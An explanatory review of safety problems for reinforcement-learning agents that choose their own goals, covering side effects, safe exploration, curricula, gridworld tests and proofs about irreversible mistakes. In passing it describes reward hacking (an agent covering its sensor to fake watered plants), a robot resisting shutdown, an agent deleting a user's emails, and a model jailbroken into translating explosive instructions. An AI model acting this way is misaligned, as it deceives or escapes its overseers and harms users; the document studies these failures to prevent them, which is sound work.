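# Safe learning for AI agents that set their own goals

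## Agents that choose their own goals and the five safety problems

Most machine-learning systems work on tasks that people set. A goal-setting agent generates or selects its own goals, practises them, and computes for itself whether it has reached them. Researchers also call such agents autotelic, from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end). Researchers build these agents because a robot in an open-ended world needs many skills, and no engineer can write a task and a scoring rule for every one. The idea is older than deep learning. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) traces it to curiosity methods of the early 1990s, which reward a program for making prediction errors or for improving its predictions.

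An agent that learns by trying things will eventually try something harmful unless something stops it. Safe exploration means trying unfamiliar actions to learn, without causing unacceptable or irreversible harm. It is one of five safety problems that researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley listed in 2016, and they described all five for agents whose designers give them a task.

Choosing a goal is different from choosing where to explore. A robot told to map a building decides which corridor to try next, but its task is still to map the building. Both are different from self-modification, in which a system rewrites its own code, memory or training data. Writers often conflate the three, although a safeguard that works for one may do nothing for the others.

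### Reinforcement learning with one goal and with many

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the consequences of its own actions. The usual model is the Markov decision process, which the survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) writes as {S, A, T, ρ₀, R}. S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions. The transition function T gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and ρ₀ gives the probabilities of the starting states. The reward function R assigns a number to every transition. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

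A policy, π, is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. Learning adjusts the policy so as to maximise the expected sum of rewards:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent has no formula for R and receives rewards only for the transitions it experiences, so it has to explore, trying different actions to learn what rewards they bring.

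In this basic version R is fixed, and so is the task. The goal-conditioned version puts a whole family of reward functions in its place, one per goal. A goal g is a pair (z_g, R_g), where z_g is a compact description, such as the coordinates of a target, and R_g is a function that measures whether the agent has got there. A common choice gives reward 1 when the relevant features of the state lie within a small distance of z_g, and 0 otherwise. At the start of an episode some procedure samples a goal from the goal space, the set of goals the agent can represent. For the length of that episode both the policy, now π(a | s, g), and the reward, now R(s, a, s′ | g), depend on g. The quantity to maximise becomes an average over goals:

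J(π) = E over g of E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁ | g) ]

One network can learn many skills in this way, partly because it can also learn from failed attempts. If a robot arm aims for one spot and ends up at another, the training program can relabel the episode as a successful attempt to reach the second spot.

In the standard goal-conditioned setup, the experimenter samples the goals and supplies the reward functions. In the survey's version, a goal-setting agent samples the goals itself. The environment is then {S, A, T, ρ₀}, which contains no reward.

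### The loop of a goal-setting agent

*CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) shows the loop in its plainest form, using a simulated robot arm facing two cubes on a table. The agent can practise four kinds of goal: reaching a point with the gripper, pushing a cube to a place on the table, lifting a cube to a point in the air, and stacking one cube on the other. Before each attempt, it selects one of the four kinds and draws a specific target at random from that kind's range. It then acts, using a single goal-conditioned policy, and stores the resulting transitions. It computes an internal reward for each transition, 0 if the outcome satisfies the goal and −1 if it does not, and then updates the policy. On about one episode in ten, it also tests itself without exploratory noise and records its successes and failures, which shape its later choice of goals.

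The agent judges its own success only in the sense that it runs the reward function. The experimenters wrote that function and decided how close the agent must get to a goal for it to count as reached.

More recent systems also propose goals automatically. In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, Pappalardo (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds with rooms and movable objects. First, a separate goal-search policy is rewarded for reaching states that the main policy would find hard to reach. A predictor network then estimates the difficulty of each candidate goal, defined as one minus the main policy's success rate after some episodes to adapt. The system picks at random among goals of intermediate difficulty, and the main policy spends several episodes on the chosen goal. Unlike the robot arm's policy, the main policy never receives the goal as an input and must infer it from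 the rewards. Pappalardo chose this design because he wanted a policy that could cope with unknown tasks later.

### Novelty, surprise and learning progress

An agent that receives no outside reward needs another signal to learn from. Intrinsic motivation is the general term for learning signals that the agent computes for itself. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that such a signal may use only what the agent observes in its lifetime, not hidden facts about the environment.

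Novelty and surprise are the two oldest candidates. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) distinguishes the two, which people often treat as synonyms. An observation is novel if the agent has not met it before, which the agent can determine only by checking some form of memory. It is surprising if it differs from what the agent expected. A colleague of ten years who turns up on a remote beach is surprising but not novel. In the model of human exploration in *Novelty is not surprise*, a state is more novel the rarer it is, and a transition is more surprising the less likely the next state was, given the last state and the action. A further variant, Bayesian surprise, measures how far an observation shifts the agent's beliefs. Pure noise shifts them very little once the agent recognises it as noise, so an agent that seeks Bayesian surprise stops seeking out static, while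 one that seeks raw prediction error may continue.

The survey of autotelic agents groups these as knowledge-based motivations, since they concern prediction. An agent that runs on them alone explores, but it represents no goal. Competence-based motivations concern control, and reward the agent for getting better at goals it has set itself. The most widely used of these signals is learning progress:

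LP = |competence now − competence earlier|

Competence is usually the agent's recent success rate at a goal, and the agent samples goals in proportion to LP. Suppose an agent has four goals. At the first it succeeds 95% of the time, as it did a while ago. At the second it has risen from 30% to 50%. At the third it has always failed. At the fourth it has slipped from 80% to 70%. The LP values are 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.1, so the agent spends two thirds of its practice on the second goal, one third on the fourth, and none on the mastered goal or the hopeless one. The absolute value is what brings back the fourth: a falling success rate signals forgetting, and the agent returns to repair it. In the robot-arm system Colas and colleagues added a random share, ε, to this rule:

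p(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) · LP(i) / Σ LP(j)

N is the number of kinds of goal. If ε is 0.2, the mastered and hopeless goals in the example each get 5% of the practice, which is enough for the agent to notice if either changes.

The designer wants to know how much the agent will improve with further practice, but the formula only approximates this from past improvement. Measuring competence also takes a lot of computation when there are thousands of goals. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) had an agent built on a language model predict its own success rate from the wording of a goal, so that practice at one goal also updated the estimates for goals with similar meanings. Among the methods that didn't need experts to group the goals, only this one let the agent master every kind of goal in their text-based test world. Learning progress has an advantage over the simpler rule of picking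 goals of middling difficulty, because that rule can select a goal that succeeds half the time by pure chance. But learning progress measures only the agent's own improvement and leaves out any damage or expense the practice causes.

### How much freedom the agent has

Researchers use the word "autotelic" broadly. The survey applies it to any architecture that selects its own goals, and even counts Agent57, a game-playing program that chooses how to balance game score against curiosity. For safety, it helps to ask exactly what the agent can choose.

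Agents have the least freedom when they choose only the subgoals for an assigned task. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a high-level policy sets a sequence of subgoals for a low-level policy, and both work toward an external reward. A cleaning robot, for example, might choose reaching the supply cupboard as a subgoal. Colas and colleagues don't count such systems as autotelic because someone else still sets the top-level goal.

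An agent has more freedom when it picks its own goals from a space that a designer has fixed. The robot arm in *CURIOUS* can stack cubes or push them, but it cannot form the goal of throwing one off the table. A fixed space can still contain infinitely many goals. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (2025) contrasts DIAYN, whose agent masters a set number of skills, with RIG, whose agent compresses its camera images into a continuous space and draws goals from anywhere in it. In Pappalardo's system, the designer chooses the function that turns states into goals. One version defines a goal by how many objects of each type the grid contains, another by the agent's position and the exact layout. Pappalardo acknowledges that this choice builds in a view of which behaviours are worth mastering.

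An agent that samples goals from the states it has visited, or from a model trained on those states, stays within its past experience. An agent that invents goals can go beyond it. The IMAGINE algorithm, which the survey describes, does this by recombining goal sentences it has already encountered into new ones that describe events it has never seen. Language models that write their own tasks can set almost any goal that a sentence can express.

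Even an agent that invents its own goals does not decide what counts as success. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) grants that intrinsic motivation and goal discovery make agents less dependent on external criteria, but concludes that full autonomy, with standards that arise from the agent's own organisation, remains unrealised. Designers can therefore still intervene, but where they can do so depends on the agent's goal space. They can delete a dangerous goal from a list of four, but they cannot check every goal in advance when the goals are an infinite space of compressed images, and still less when they are all possible sentences.

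### What it means for a machine to intend something

Describing goals as an agent's "own" raises the question of intent. In the minimal sense, an agent acts with intent when it represents a goal and acts to bring it about. This definition does not require consciousness. Two other accounts are more precise, and they disagree about a case that matters for safety.

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) starts from the definitions of intent in criminal law. An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, estimates that its action can cause the result, and aims at the result. If the agent has no visible explicit aim, the last condition is met when some alternative action looked less likely to cause the result. The result need not be probable. An assassin who hits a target from a hopeless distance still intended to hit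 it. An agent also intends every necessary step towards a result it intends. Ashton then adds oblique intent, which covers side effects that the agent regards as almost certain if its plan succeeds. Someone who plants an unreliable bomb on an airliner to collect insurance on the plane obliquely intends the passengers' deaths, because they are nearly certain to die if the bomb explodes. Ashton's last category, ulterior intent, is a present commitment to act in a certain way later if a certain situation arises.

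These definitions assume that an agent has plans and aims, but Ashton points out that an agent early in reinforcement learning has little of either. It picks actions more or less at random to learn about the world. Because it explores to find out what an action does, it can hardly intend the result. Harm done at that stage looks more like recklessness, which in law means consciously taking an unreasonable risk, or negligence, which means being unaware of a risk the agent should have known about.

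For goal-setting agents, there is no particular moment when exploration stops and intention begins. A robot arm practising stacking aims to build a stack from its first attempt, but it starts without a usable estimate of which movements will produce one. It gains that estimate with practice, so by Ashton's criteria, the case for calling the outcome intended grows stronger as training goes on.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention through the agent's reasons. Alice waters her plants to make them grow; if they were certain to grow anyway, she would not bother. In general, an agent that took action a intended outcome o if there is an alternative a′ for which

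E[U | a] ≤ E[U | a′, with o guaranteed]

Here U is the agent's utility. If o were guaranteed, the agent would lose nothing by acting differently. When several outcomes together gave the reason for acting, the definition uses the smallest set that makes the inequality hold, which excludes incidental effects. Means to an end also count as intended. For example, a robot that resists being switched off while fetching coffee intends to resist, because it would not need to if it were guaranteed to stay on.

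The two accounts of intent treat side effects differently. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, knowing the fire will destroy Alice's car. Ward and colleagues count the loss of the car as unintended, because Bob would still burn down the garage if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. Ashton's oblique intent includes the loss. A robot practising a harmless goal of its own might likewise wreck the room as a known side effect, and a safeguard that screens only for harmful intent in the narrower sense would not stop it.

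The narrower definition lets observers test an agent's intentions without looking inside it, by guaranteeing the outcome and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues applied this test to published experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs right to collect a coin. An agent that had trained with the coin always at the far end kept running when experimenters put a coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not, on its own, its reason for running. An agent that had trained with coins in varied places did change course. The test can give misleading results. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused once the user claimed they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, but a likelier explanation is that the added sentence alerted it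 to what the text was.

### The five problems, as first stated

The five safety problems come from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper covers accidents, which it defines as cases where a human designer had an objective or task in mind, but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. It illustrates each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

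The first problem is negative side effects. A cleaning robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. The designer's objective mentions dirt but not vases, so it gives vases no value. Listing and penalising every possible kind of breakage is hopeless, so the natural remedy is a general penalty on changing the environment, but this is hard to define. If the penalty measures distance from the starting state, the robot will resist changes that other people make. If it compares the outcome with what would have happened had the robot done nothing, the designer must define "nothing", since it isn't safe for a robot carrying a heavy box to suddenly stop acting. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also considers penalising empowerment, a measure of how much information an agent's actions carry about what happens next, which intrinsic-motivation researchers usually reward. Empowerment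 is a flawed safety measure because a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for only one bit.

Reward hacking occurs when an agent satisfies the letter of its objective but not the intent behind it. A robot rewarded for seeing no messes can disable its vision, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans can make more of them. Amodei and colleagues trace such failures to several general causes, including rewards that depend on imperfect sensors and measures that track the real aim only until something optimises them hard. These behaviours count as hacks only if they violate a designer's informal intent.

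In the third problem, scalable oversight, the designer knows the right objective but cannot practically apply it often. The robot should throw out stray sweet wrappers and keep stray phones. It could ask people whether they have lost anything, but not about every object. The paper's main proposal is a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent sees its true reward on only a small fraction of episodes, such as a random tenth, and must learn substitutes that are easier to measure for the rest. The designer's judgement still defines the true reward, and the agent's task is to estimate it.

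Safe exploration is the problem of letting an agent experiment without causing disasters. A cleaning robot should try different ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Common exploration methods ignore this risk. One acts at random some of the time, and another assumes that whatever it has not tried is good. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" adds that strategies that follow a coherent plan over many steps may do more harm than random actions, because they can carry a bad plan through. A goal-setting agent explores this way, since it holds one target for a whole episode. Engineers often use a fixed override, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground, which works while the dangers are few and known in advance. For harder cases, the paper suggests practising in simulation, exploring freely only where every mistake is recoverable,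 or allowing only actions from which a trusted policy could rescue the agent. All of these methods aim to prevent exploration whose long-term value, such as a cleaner office, is outweighed by the harm it does.

Robustness to distributional shift, the last of the five problems, concerns how a system behaves in conditions unlike those it was trained in. Harsh cleaning products that work on a factory floor can damage an office, and a robot that has never seen a pet may try to wash one with soap. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says a system should often perform well in the new conditions, and should recognise when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or call for help. The paper describes one distribution of situations for training and another for use, with the same job in both, but an agent that picks its own goals keeps moving into new situations and changing its job.

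## What changes in each problem when the agent chooses the goal

Amodei and colleagues sorted their five problems by whether the designer chose the wrong objective, the designer could not check the right objective often, or the agent had learned too little to pursue the right objective safely. An agent that sets its own goals has no assigned objective to judge as right or wrong, so all five problems need restating. Few researchers have tested the restated problems directly, and most of the support for them comes from definitions and examples.

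### Side effects without a main task

If people order a robot to carry a box across a room, a vase it breaks on the way is clearly a side effect. A robot that sets its own goals might break a vase while practising with boxes, or because it chose "vase in pieces" as its goal. A penalty for incidental damage would cover only the first case.

A general penalty on changing the environment applies both to breaking a vase and to moving boxes for practice, but the designer has to decide how large to make it. With an assigned task, the designer can weigh the penalty against the value of completing the task. An agent that sets its own goals rewards itself for reaching whatever goal it picked, so its internal reward can outweigh the penalty for any change. If the designer raises the penalty enough to protect the vase, the agent may also stop practising with boxes.

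Amodei and colleagues argued that the world is already fairly good by human standards, so a random change is more likely to make it worse than better. This argument still applies when the agent chooses its own goals. It probably matters more in that case, because goals chosen for novelty or learning progress have no particular connection to what people want.

Learning what to avoid may become easier when an agent chooses its own goals. Amodei and colleagues suggested learning a side-effect penalty from many tasks at once, since side effects vary less than tasks do. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. An agent that practises hundreds of goals in one room would have plenty of tasks to learn from, although people would still have to say which outcomes count as damage.

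Penalties on irreversible change don't need an assigned task either. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small grid world where the short route to a target pushes a box into a spot where the agent can't move it back, while a longer route keeps the box movable. Keeping it movable makes sense under almost any goal. Other methods penalize the agent for losing the ability to carry out possible future tasks, which suits an agent whose future goals nobody knows.

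### Reward hacking when the agent marks its own work

An agent that rewards itself for each success, like those in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021), could choose goals that are already met, such as "the cube is on the table" when the cube is already there. Choosing goals by learning progress mostly prevents this, because a success rate that stays at 100% shows no progress.

Learning progress offers less protection when the agent misjudges its success. In another of the grid worlds, an agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered, and it can put a bucket over its head that makes all of them look watered. Both learning algorithms that Leike and colleagues tried learned to use the bucket. If a goal-setting agent had "all tomatoes watered" on its list and discovered the bucket halfway through training, its measured success would climb steeply. This would count as learning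 progress, so the agent would practise the trick more and lose interest only after it worked every time.

Amodei and colleagues proposed training the reward function in advance and freezing it so that the agent cannot influence it. They acknowledged that this prevents any further learning of the reward. That matters little for a robot with one job, but an agent that keeps inventing goals needs new tests of success. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) lists reward hacking among the risks of open-ended evolution, and researchers have measured reward hacking in language models that improve themselves.

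Agents can also get stuck on noise. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to the earliest curiosity programs, which used prediction error itself as the reward. Static on a television screen never becomes predictable, so it keeps producing reward. The first fix, from 1991, rewarded decreases in prediction error over time. A later fix measured prediction error only on features of the scene that the agent can affect, which excludes ordinary static. This later fix fails if the agent has a remote control, because the agent can then change the channel but still cannot predict what will appear.

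*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the maze's reward consistently after long enough training. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) calls robust exploration near such distractions an open problem and returns to learning progress as the remedy, because an agent can't get better at predicting static.

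That remedy depends on measuring progress accurately. An agent might have the goal of making a tossed coin land heads, and estimate its progress by comparing its last 20 attempts with the 20 before. Its true progress is zero, but luck alone will make the two success rates differ by about 0.125 on average. The usual formula takes the absolute value of this difference, so the agent counts bad luck as progress too. With 200 attempts in each group, the average difference falls to about 0.04. Most noise only wastes the agent's time, but breaking glass, fire and startled people are also hard to predict, so an agent drawn to noise could cause harm.

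### Oversight of goals as well as actions

Scalable oversight originally assumed a true reward, but nobody has one for a goal the agent chose itself. A human supervisor must first decide whether the goal is acceptable, then whether the agent has reached it, and then whether it did so in an acceptable way. Some formal frameworks try to provide a standard for these judgments by having people state a purpose, meaning what a robot should learn, do or avoid in any environment.

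The extra judgement can also save work. Amodei and colleagues doubted that people could check a robot's exploratory actions, because there may be too many and they may come too fast. A goal-setting agent typically holds one goal for a whole episode, so a person could veto "throw the glass" once, before the arm moves. This works best if the goals are sentences people can read. Even then, the agent might pursue an approved goal in a way the supervisor hasn't approved, such as clearing the table by sweeping everything onto the floor.

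Supervisors can also influence how the agent comes up with goals. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) calls agents "teachable" if they generate their own goals but social partners can influence how they do so. Teaching an agent this way reduces the number of goals supervisors have to veto, provided the agent applies what it learned to goals the teacher never saw. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, expect human review to fall short as the agents' output grows in volume and complexity. They propose layers of automated monitors, in which those that need little compute screen everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable ones.

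### Distributional shift that the agent causes

A novelty-seeking agent creates its own distributional shift by looking for unfamiliar conditions. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named the general phenomenon of an algorithm changing the distribution of its own inputs. Its main example is a recommendation system whose choices alter users' tastes or drive some users away. Krueger and colleagues worried that systems might learn to exploit such changes when designers would not want them to. A novelty-seeking agent's incentive to cause shift is explicit, because the designer rewards it for leaving familiar conditions.

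Small changes can cause failure. Leike and colleagues used two algorithms to train agents to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, then moved the bridge by one cell. Reaching the far side was worth 50 points, but in the new layout the agents averaged −72.5 with one algorithm and −78.5 with the other. Some ran into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

Those agents had finished learning before the bridge moved. A goal-setting agent usually keeps learning, and often picks new goals from among those it has already achieved, so its circumstances may change more gradually. It may also measure how unfamiliar its situation is, which is close to what Amodei and colleagues wanted from a robust system. But a curious agent treats a high reading as a reason to continue, when a cautious one would stop or ask for help. A learned safety check will also be least reliable in unfamiliar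 situations, and Amodei and colleagues warned that such checks can fail silently.

### Danger in the goal and on the way to it

Amodei and colleagues illustrated how a little knowledge can make exploration safer by asking whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers. The goal is harmless, and only one of the two ways of reaching it is dangerous. If the goal were to wrestle a tiger, every way of reaching it would be dangerous. Assuming its designer chose a sensible task, an agent with an assigned task mainly risks choosing a dangerous method, while an agent that sets its own goals may also choose a dangerous goal.

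Curiosity protects against neither, except by accident. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) discusses a curiosity-driven game player that learned to avoid dying only because dying sent it back to the start of the level, which it had already seen. If dying had led somewhere new, the curiosity signal would have rewarded dying.

Both dangers arise in this invented example. A household robot practises three goals, choosing among them in proportion to its learning progress on each. To succeed at the third goal, it must hit a chosen spot on the wall with a drinking glass.

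| Goal | Earlier success rate | Current success rate | Learning progress | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 25% |
| Opening a drawer | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 2.5% |
| Throwing glasses | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 72.5% |

The rule is working as its designer intended. The robot is improving fastest at throwing glasses, so it spends nearly three quarters of its practice on that. It will move on once its aim stops improving, but by then it will have broken many glasses. If its aim later gets worse, the rule will make it practise throwing again.

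The obvious response is to delete the glass goal, which leaves about 91% of practice for blocks and 9% for the drawer. Both goals are harmless, but the arm still has to move through a room with glasses in it. Suppose that each permitted attempt has a 0.2% chance of knocking a glass off a shelf, independently of the others. The chance of at least one breakage in 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

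or about 86%. To bring that down to 1%, the designer would have to cut the risk per attempt to about one in 100,000. Filtering goals cannot do this, because the remaining danger lies in the movements.

A strict limit on movements could in principle replace the filter, because it would stop the robot from throwing a glass at a wall even if the robot had chosen that goal. But a robot that kept the goal would spend much of its practice attempting movements that the limit blocks, and any gap in the limit would matter more. The robot therefore needs the filter to reject such goals as well as the limit to block unsafe movements.

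Some existing limits on actions, such as exploring only where every mistake is recoverable, still apply when the agent chooses the goal because they don't refer to a task. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) describes open-ended search as an unusually aggressive form of exploration and expresses the hope that safe-exploration methods will transfer to it. A robot that sets its own goals also has an advantage over one ordered to do something dangerous, because it can practise something else instead of having to take the risk or fail.

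### Control and creativity

The designer of the glass-throwing robot wanted useful skills but wrote down a rule about learning progress. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue that such gaps between what a designer wants and what they specify are a general feature of open-ended search, in which algorithms keep producing new things, as biological evolution does, instead of optimising toward one specified result. Open-ended search includes goal-setting agents, but also systems that might one day design new learning algorithms.

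What the designer ultimately wants can differ from the incentives built into the search, and both can differ from the incentives of the agents it produces. In ordinary machine learning, the first two are nearly the same, because someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the designer has to guess which incentives will lead to invention. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction rather than intelligence itself, yet it produced intelligent people. People in turn pursue things that once helped their ancestors reproduce, such as rich food, even when these now harm them.

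This indirectness is why Ecoffet and colleagues think creativity reduces control. They compare two societies trying to invent the same technology. In one, a central agency decides what scientists study and what they may tell each other, and progress suffers. In the other, everyone studies what they like and publishes everything, including better ways to make weapons. Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know the best point between the two.

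They do pose questions about the trade-off that researchers could investigate. One is how predictable a search's results are. An experimenter could test this by pausing a search, copying it, and continuing the copies with different random numbers to see how far they diverge. Another is whether anyone can steer a search, for instance by training a controller that receives an exact statement of the desired outcome and sets the incentives. They also ask which kinds of human input help most, whether people can interpret designs unlike any they have seen, and how well behaviour learned in simulation carries over to the real world.

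Selective discovery, the question closest to safe exploration, is whether a search can find good solutions without ever evaluating a catastrophic one. One suggested benchmark is to find as many new robot behaviours as possible without once testing a behaviour that crashes into a wall. This standard is demanding for a goal-setting agent because, without prior knowledge, it finds out that a goal is dangerous by attempting it.

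Ecoffet and colleagues had mostly biological evidence, and it is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control a pest devastated wildlife and left the pest alone. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations. They even question whether agents should always keep to the incentives that produced them, since much of what people value, such as art and justice, came from not putting reproduction first. But life on Earth is a single case, so it gives little basis for optimism about machines.

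Sheth and colleagues put part of this argument into mathematics. Let R_t(A) be the harm that an observer with the knowledge available at time t expects from an output A, and let ε be the most harm that anyone will accept. A safety certificate issued at time t fails if one later output passes and a still later one does not:

R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε but R_t(A_t\*) > ε, where t < t′ < t\*

By definition, an open-ended system eventually produces outputs that are harder to predict for an observer who has stopped learning. Those outputs need not be harmful, since a program could compose surprising but harmless tunes forever. The definition therefore explains why passing an old test doesn't show that new behaviour is safe, but it doesn't determine how often new behaviour is dangerous.

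Sheth and colleagues also assert that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two must worsen the third. They don't derive this, and a better simulator might improve all three. Their most vivid incident is an agent that began deleting a user's emails after it lost an instruction to ask first. The agent was pursuing its assigned task, so the incident is a better example of fragile memory than of an agent choosing its own goals.

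### Whether easy-to-hard practice is safer

A more hopeful argument is that a self-paced learner starts with easy goals and attempts hard ones only once it can do them safely. *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning* (Toonen and Simão, 2025) makes a version of this argument. A curriculum, an ordered series of training tasks, can speed up learning and let the agent learn in safer, more controlled settings before it reaches the real one.

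*Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments relevant to agents that choose their own goals. In a simulated maze, the agent starts in the bottom left corner and must learn to reach goals along the top. It incurs a cost whenever it enters a hazardous area in between. In two more realistic simulations, the agent drives a car to a goal or pushes a box there. The researchers set the permitted cost at zero and added up the excess over the whole of training.

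CURROT, a leading curriculum method, began with goals near the start and moved them steadily toward the top row. The direct path for those goals ran through the hazards, so many early goals lay inside the hazardous area. The agent could reach these goals quickly, which made them both easy and dangerous. The comparison also included ALP-GMM, which chooses goals by absolute learning progress, much like the rule in the glass example. In the maze, its violations rose very rapidly, and it still failed to learn the final goals.

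Training with a curriculum was sometimes safer than training without one. Agents that practised only the final goals had the fewest violations in the maze, but they had among the most in the other simulations, and they did not learn reliably. Koprulu and colleagues' method did best overall. It first proposes goals that the agent can pursue with few violations, then goals that earn high reward, and only then moves toward the final set. Of the methods that ended with no violations and the highest success rates, it had the fewest violations during training in all three simulations.

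So starting with easy goals helps only if danger counts in deciding which goals are easy, and someone has to supply the measure of danger. The experiments were also small, with five or ten training runs per method in each simulation, and every method trained agents toward final goals that the experimenters had chosen. An agent with no assigned final goal might encounter hazards more or less often.

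A teacher can also make a curriculum safer by stepping in. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020), an automated teacher chooses protective interventions for a learner and changes them as the learner improves. All of the protection comes from these interventions, and none from the learner's own choice of pace.

### Tests that assume an assigned reward

Koprulu and colleagues could count violations because they defined a cost separate from the reward. Many safety tests combine cost and reward. In AI Safety Gridworlds, the agent sees a reward, R, and the experimenters keep a hidden performance score, R\*, that reflects what they really want. Leike and colleagues call a test a specification problem if R and R\* differ, and a robustness problem if they are the same but something makes good performance difficult. The tomato world is a specification problem because R counts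 the plants that look watered, while R\* counts the plants that have actually been watered.

A goal-setting agent receives no R, so there is nothing to compare with R\*. Substituting the agent's internal reward doesn't help much, because that reward changes with every goal and would differ from R\* even if the agent were doing something harmless.

R\* also causes a problem because it combines safety with finishing the task. In the box world, the agent gains 50 points for reaching the target, loses one for each step, and loses up to ten for leaving the box stuck. An agent that goes straight to the target and leaves the box stuck scores well above zero, while one that spends all 100 steps practising harmless movements scores −100. Leike and colleagues knew that an agent that does nothing can score below an unsafe one, and accepted this because R\* was meant to represent everything the designer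 wanted.

"AI Safety Gridworlds" also notes that robustness problems tend to correct themselves, since an agent that becomes more robust earns more reward. An agent that can change its goal has less incentive to become robust. If the bridge over the lava moves, the agent can give up on crossing and practise something else, which is safe but doesn't make it more robust.

One of the tests, the island world, needs little change. A robot that is not waterproof must reach a target without touching the water, even while it is learning, and it can always observe its distance from the shore. Both algorithms learned to reach the target, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times, because neither could use the distance signal. The rule against touching water applies whatever the robot is trying to do, so an experimenter could remove the target, let the agent choose where on the island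 to go, and count its steps into the water from the first attempt onward.

The experimenter would also need a separate measure of what the agent had learned, because otherwise a robot that never moved would get a perfect result. Sheth and colleagues add that the tests should change as the agent's abilities grow, since the agent soon runs out of things to discover on a fixed island. But if the islands keep changing, the number of wet robots may fall only because the newer islands have less shoreline.

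## Mathematical results on exploring when some mistakes cannot be undone

The agents in the island world could step into the water more than 100 times because each fall ended only one episode, and the next began on dry land. Most proofs that an exploration algorithm works similarly assume that the environment is ergodic, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. This assumption fails for a robot that can break. Several researchers have worked out what an agent can still guarantee when the environment contains traps, but most studied agents that work for an external reward, so their results need some adapting before they apply to agents that set their own goals.

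### Safety as the ability to return

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, defined safe exploration as keeping a way back. A robot leaves its home state s₀ and explores with a policy π_o until some unpredictable time T, when its operators recall it. The policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy π_r for which

P(the robot reaches s₀ by following π_r from wherever it is at time T) ≥ δ

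The robot doesn't know exactly how its environment works, so this probability averages over every environment it considers possible. With δ = 0.98, the robot accepts a 2% chance of being unable to return.

Simpler definitions of safety fail. A list of forbidden actions doesn't account for how often the robot takes an action, and one with a small risk may be acceptable once but not a hundred times. The robot also needs a single return plan that is likely to work across all the possibilities. Knowing that a way back exists isn't enough, because the robot might be certain that one of two corridors leads home and the other is a trap without knowing which.

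Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so an efficient method for every case would also solve many problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. The proof turns a logical formula into a map in which each passage is open only if a certain variable is true. A way home is possible exactly when some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula.

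Their algorithm therefore checks a stricter condition. The condition replaces the many possible environments with one average environment and subtracts a penalty for each step whose outcome is uncertain. The resulting value is never higher than the true chance of returning, so every policy that passes is safe, although the check also rejects some safe policies. The algorithm first finds the best return policy, then the most informative outward policy that meets the condition.

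In a simulation based on real Martian terrain, a rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5, so it could get trapped in craters. Without the constraint, the rover soon got stuck in one, after reducing the uncertainty of its height map by 3,214 units of entropy. With the constraint, the reduction was 7,680 at δ = 0.98 and 35,975 at δ = 0.70. Caution improved exploration here because a stuck rover cannot gather new information, but too much caution limited exploration, and at δ = 1 the rover could not explore at all.

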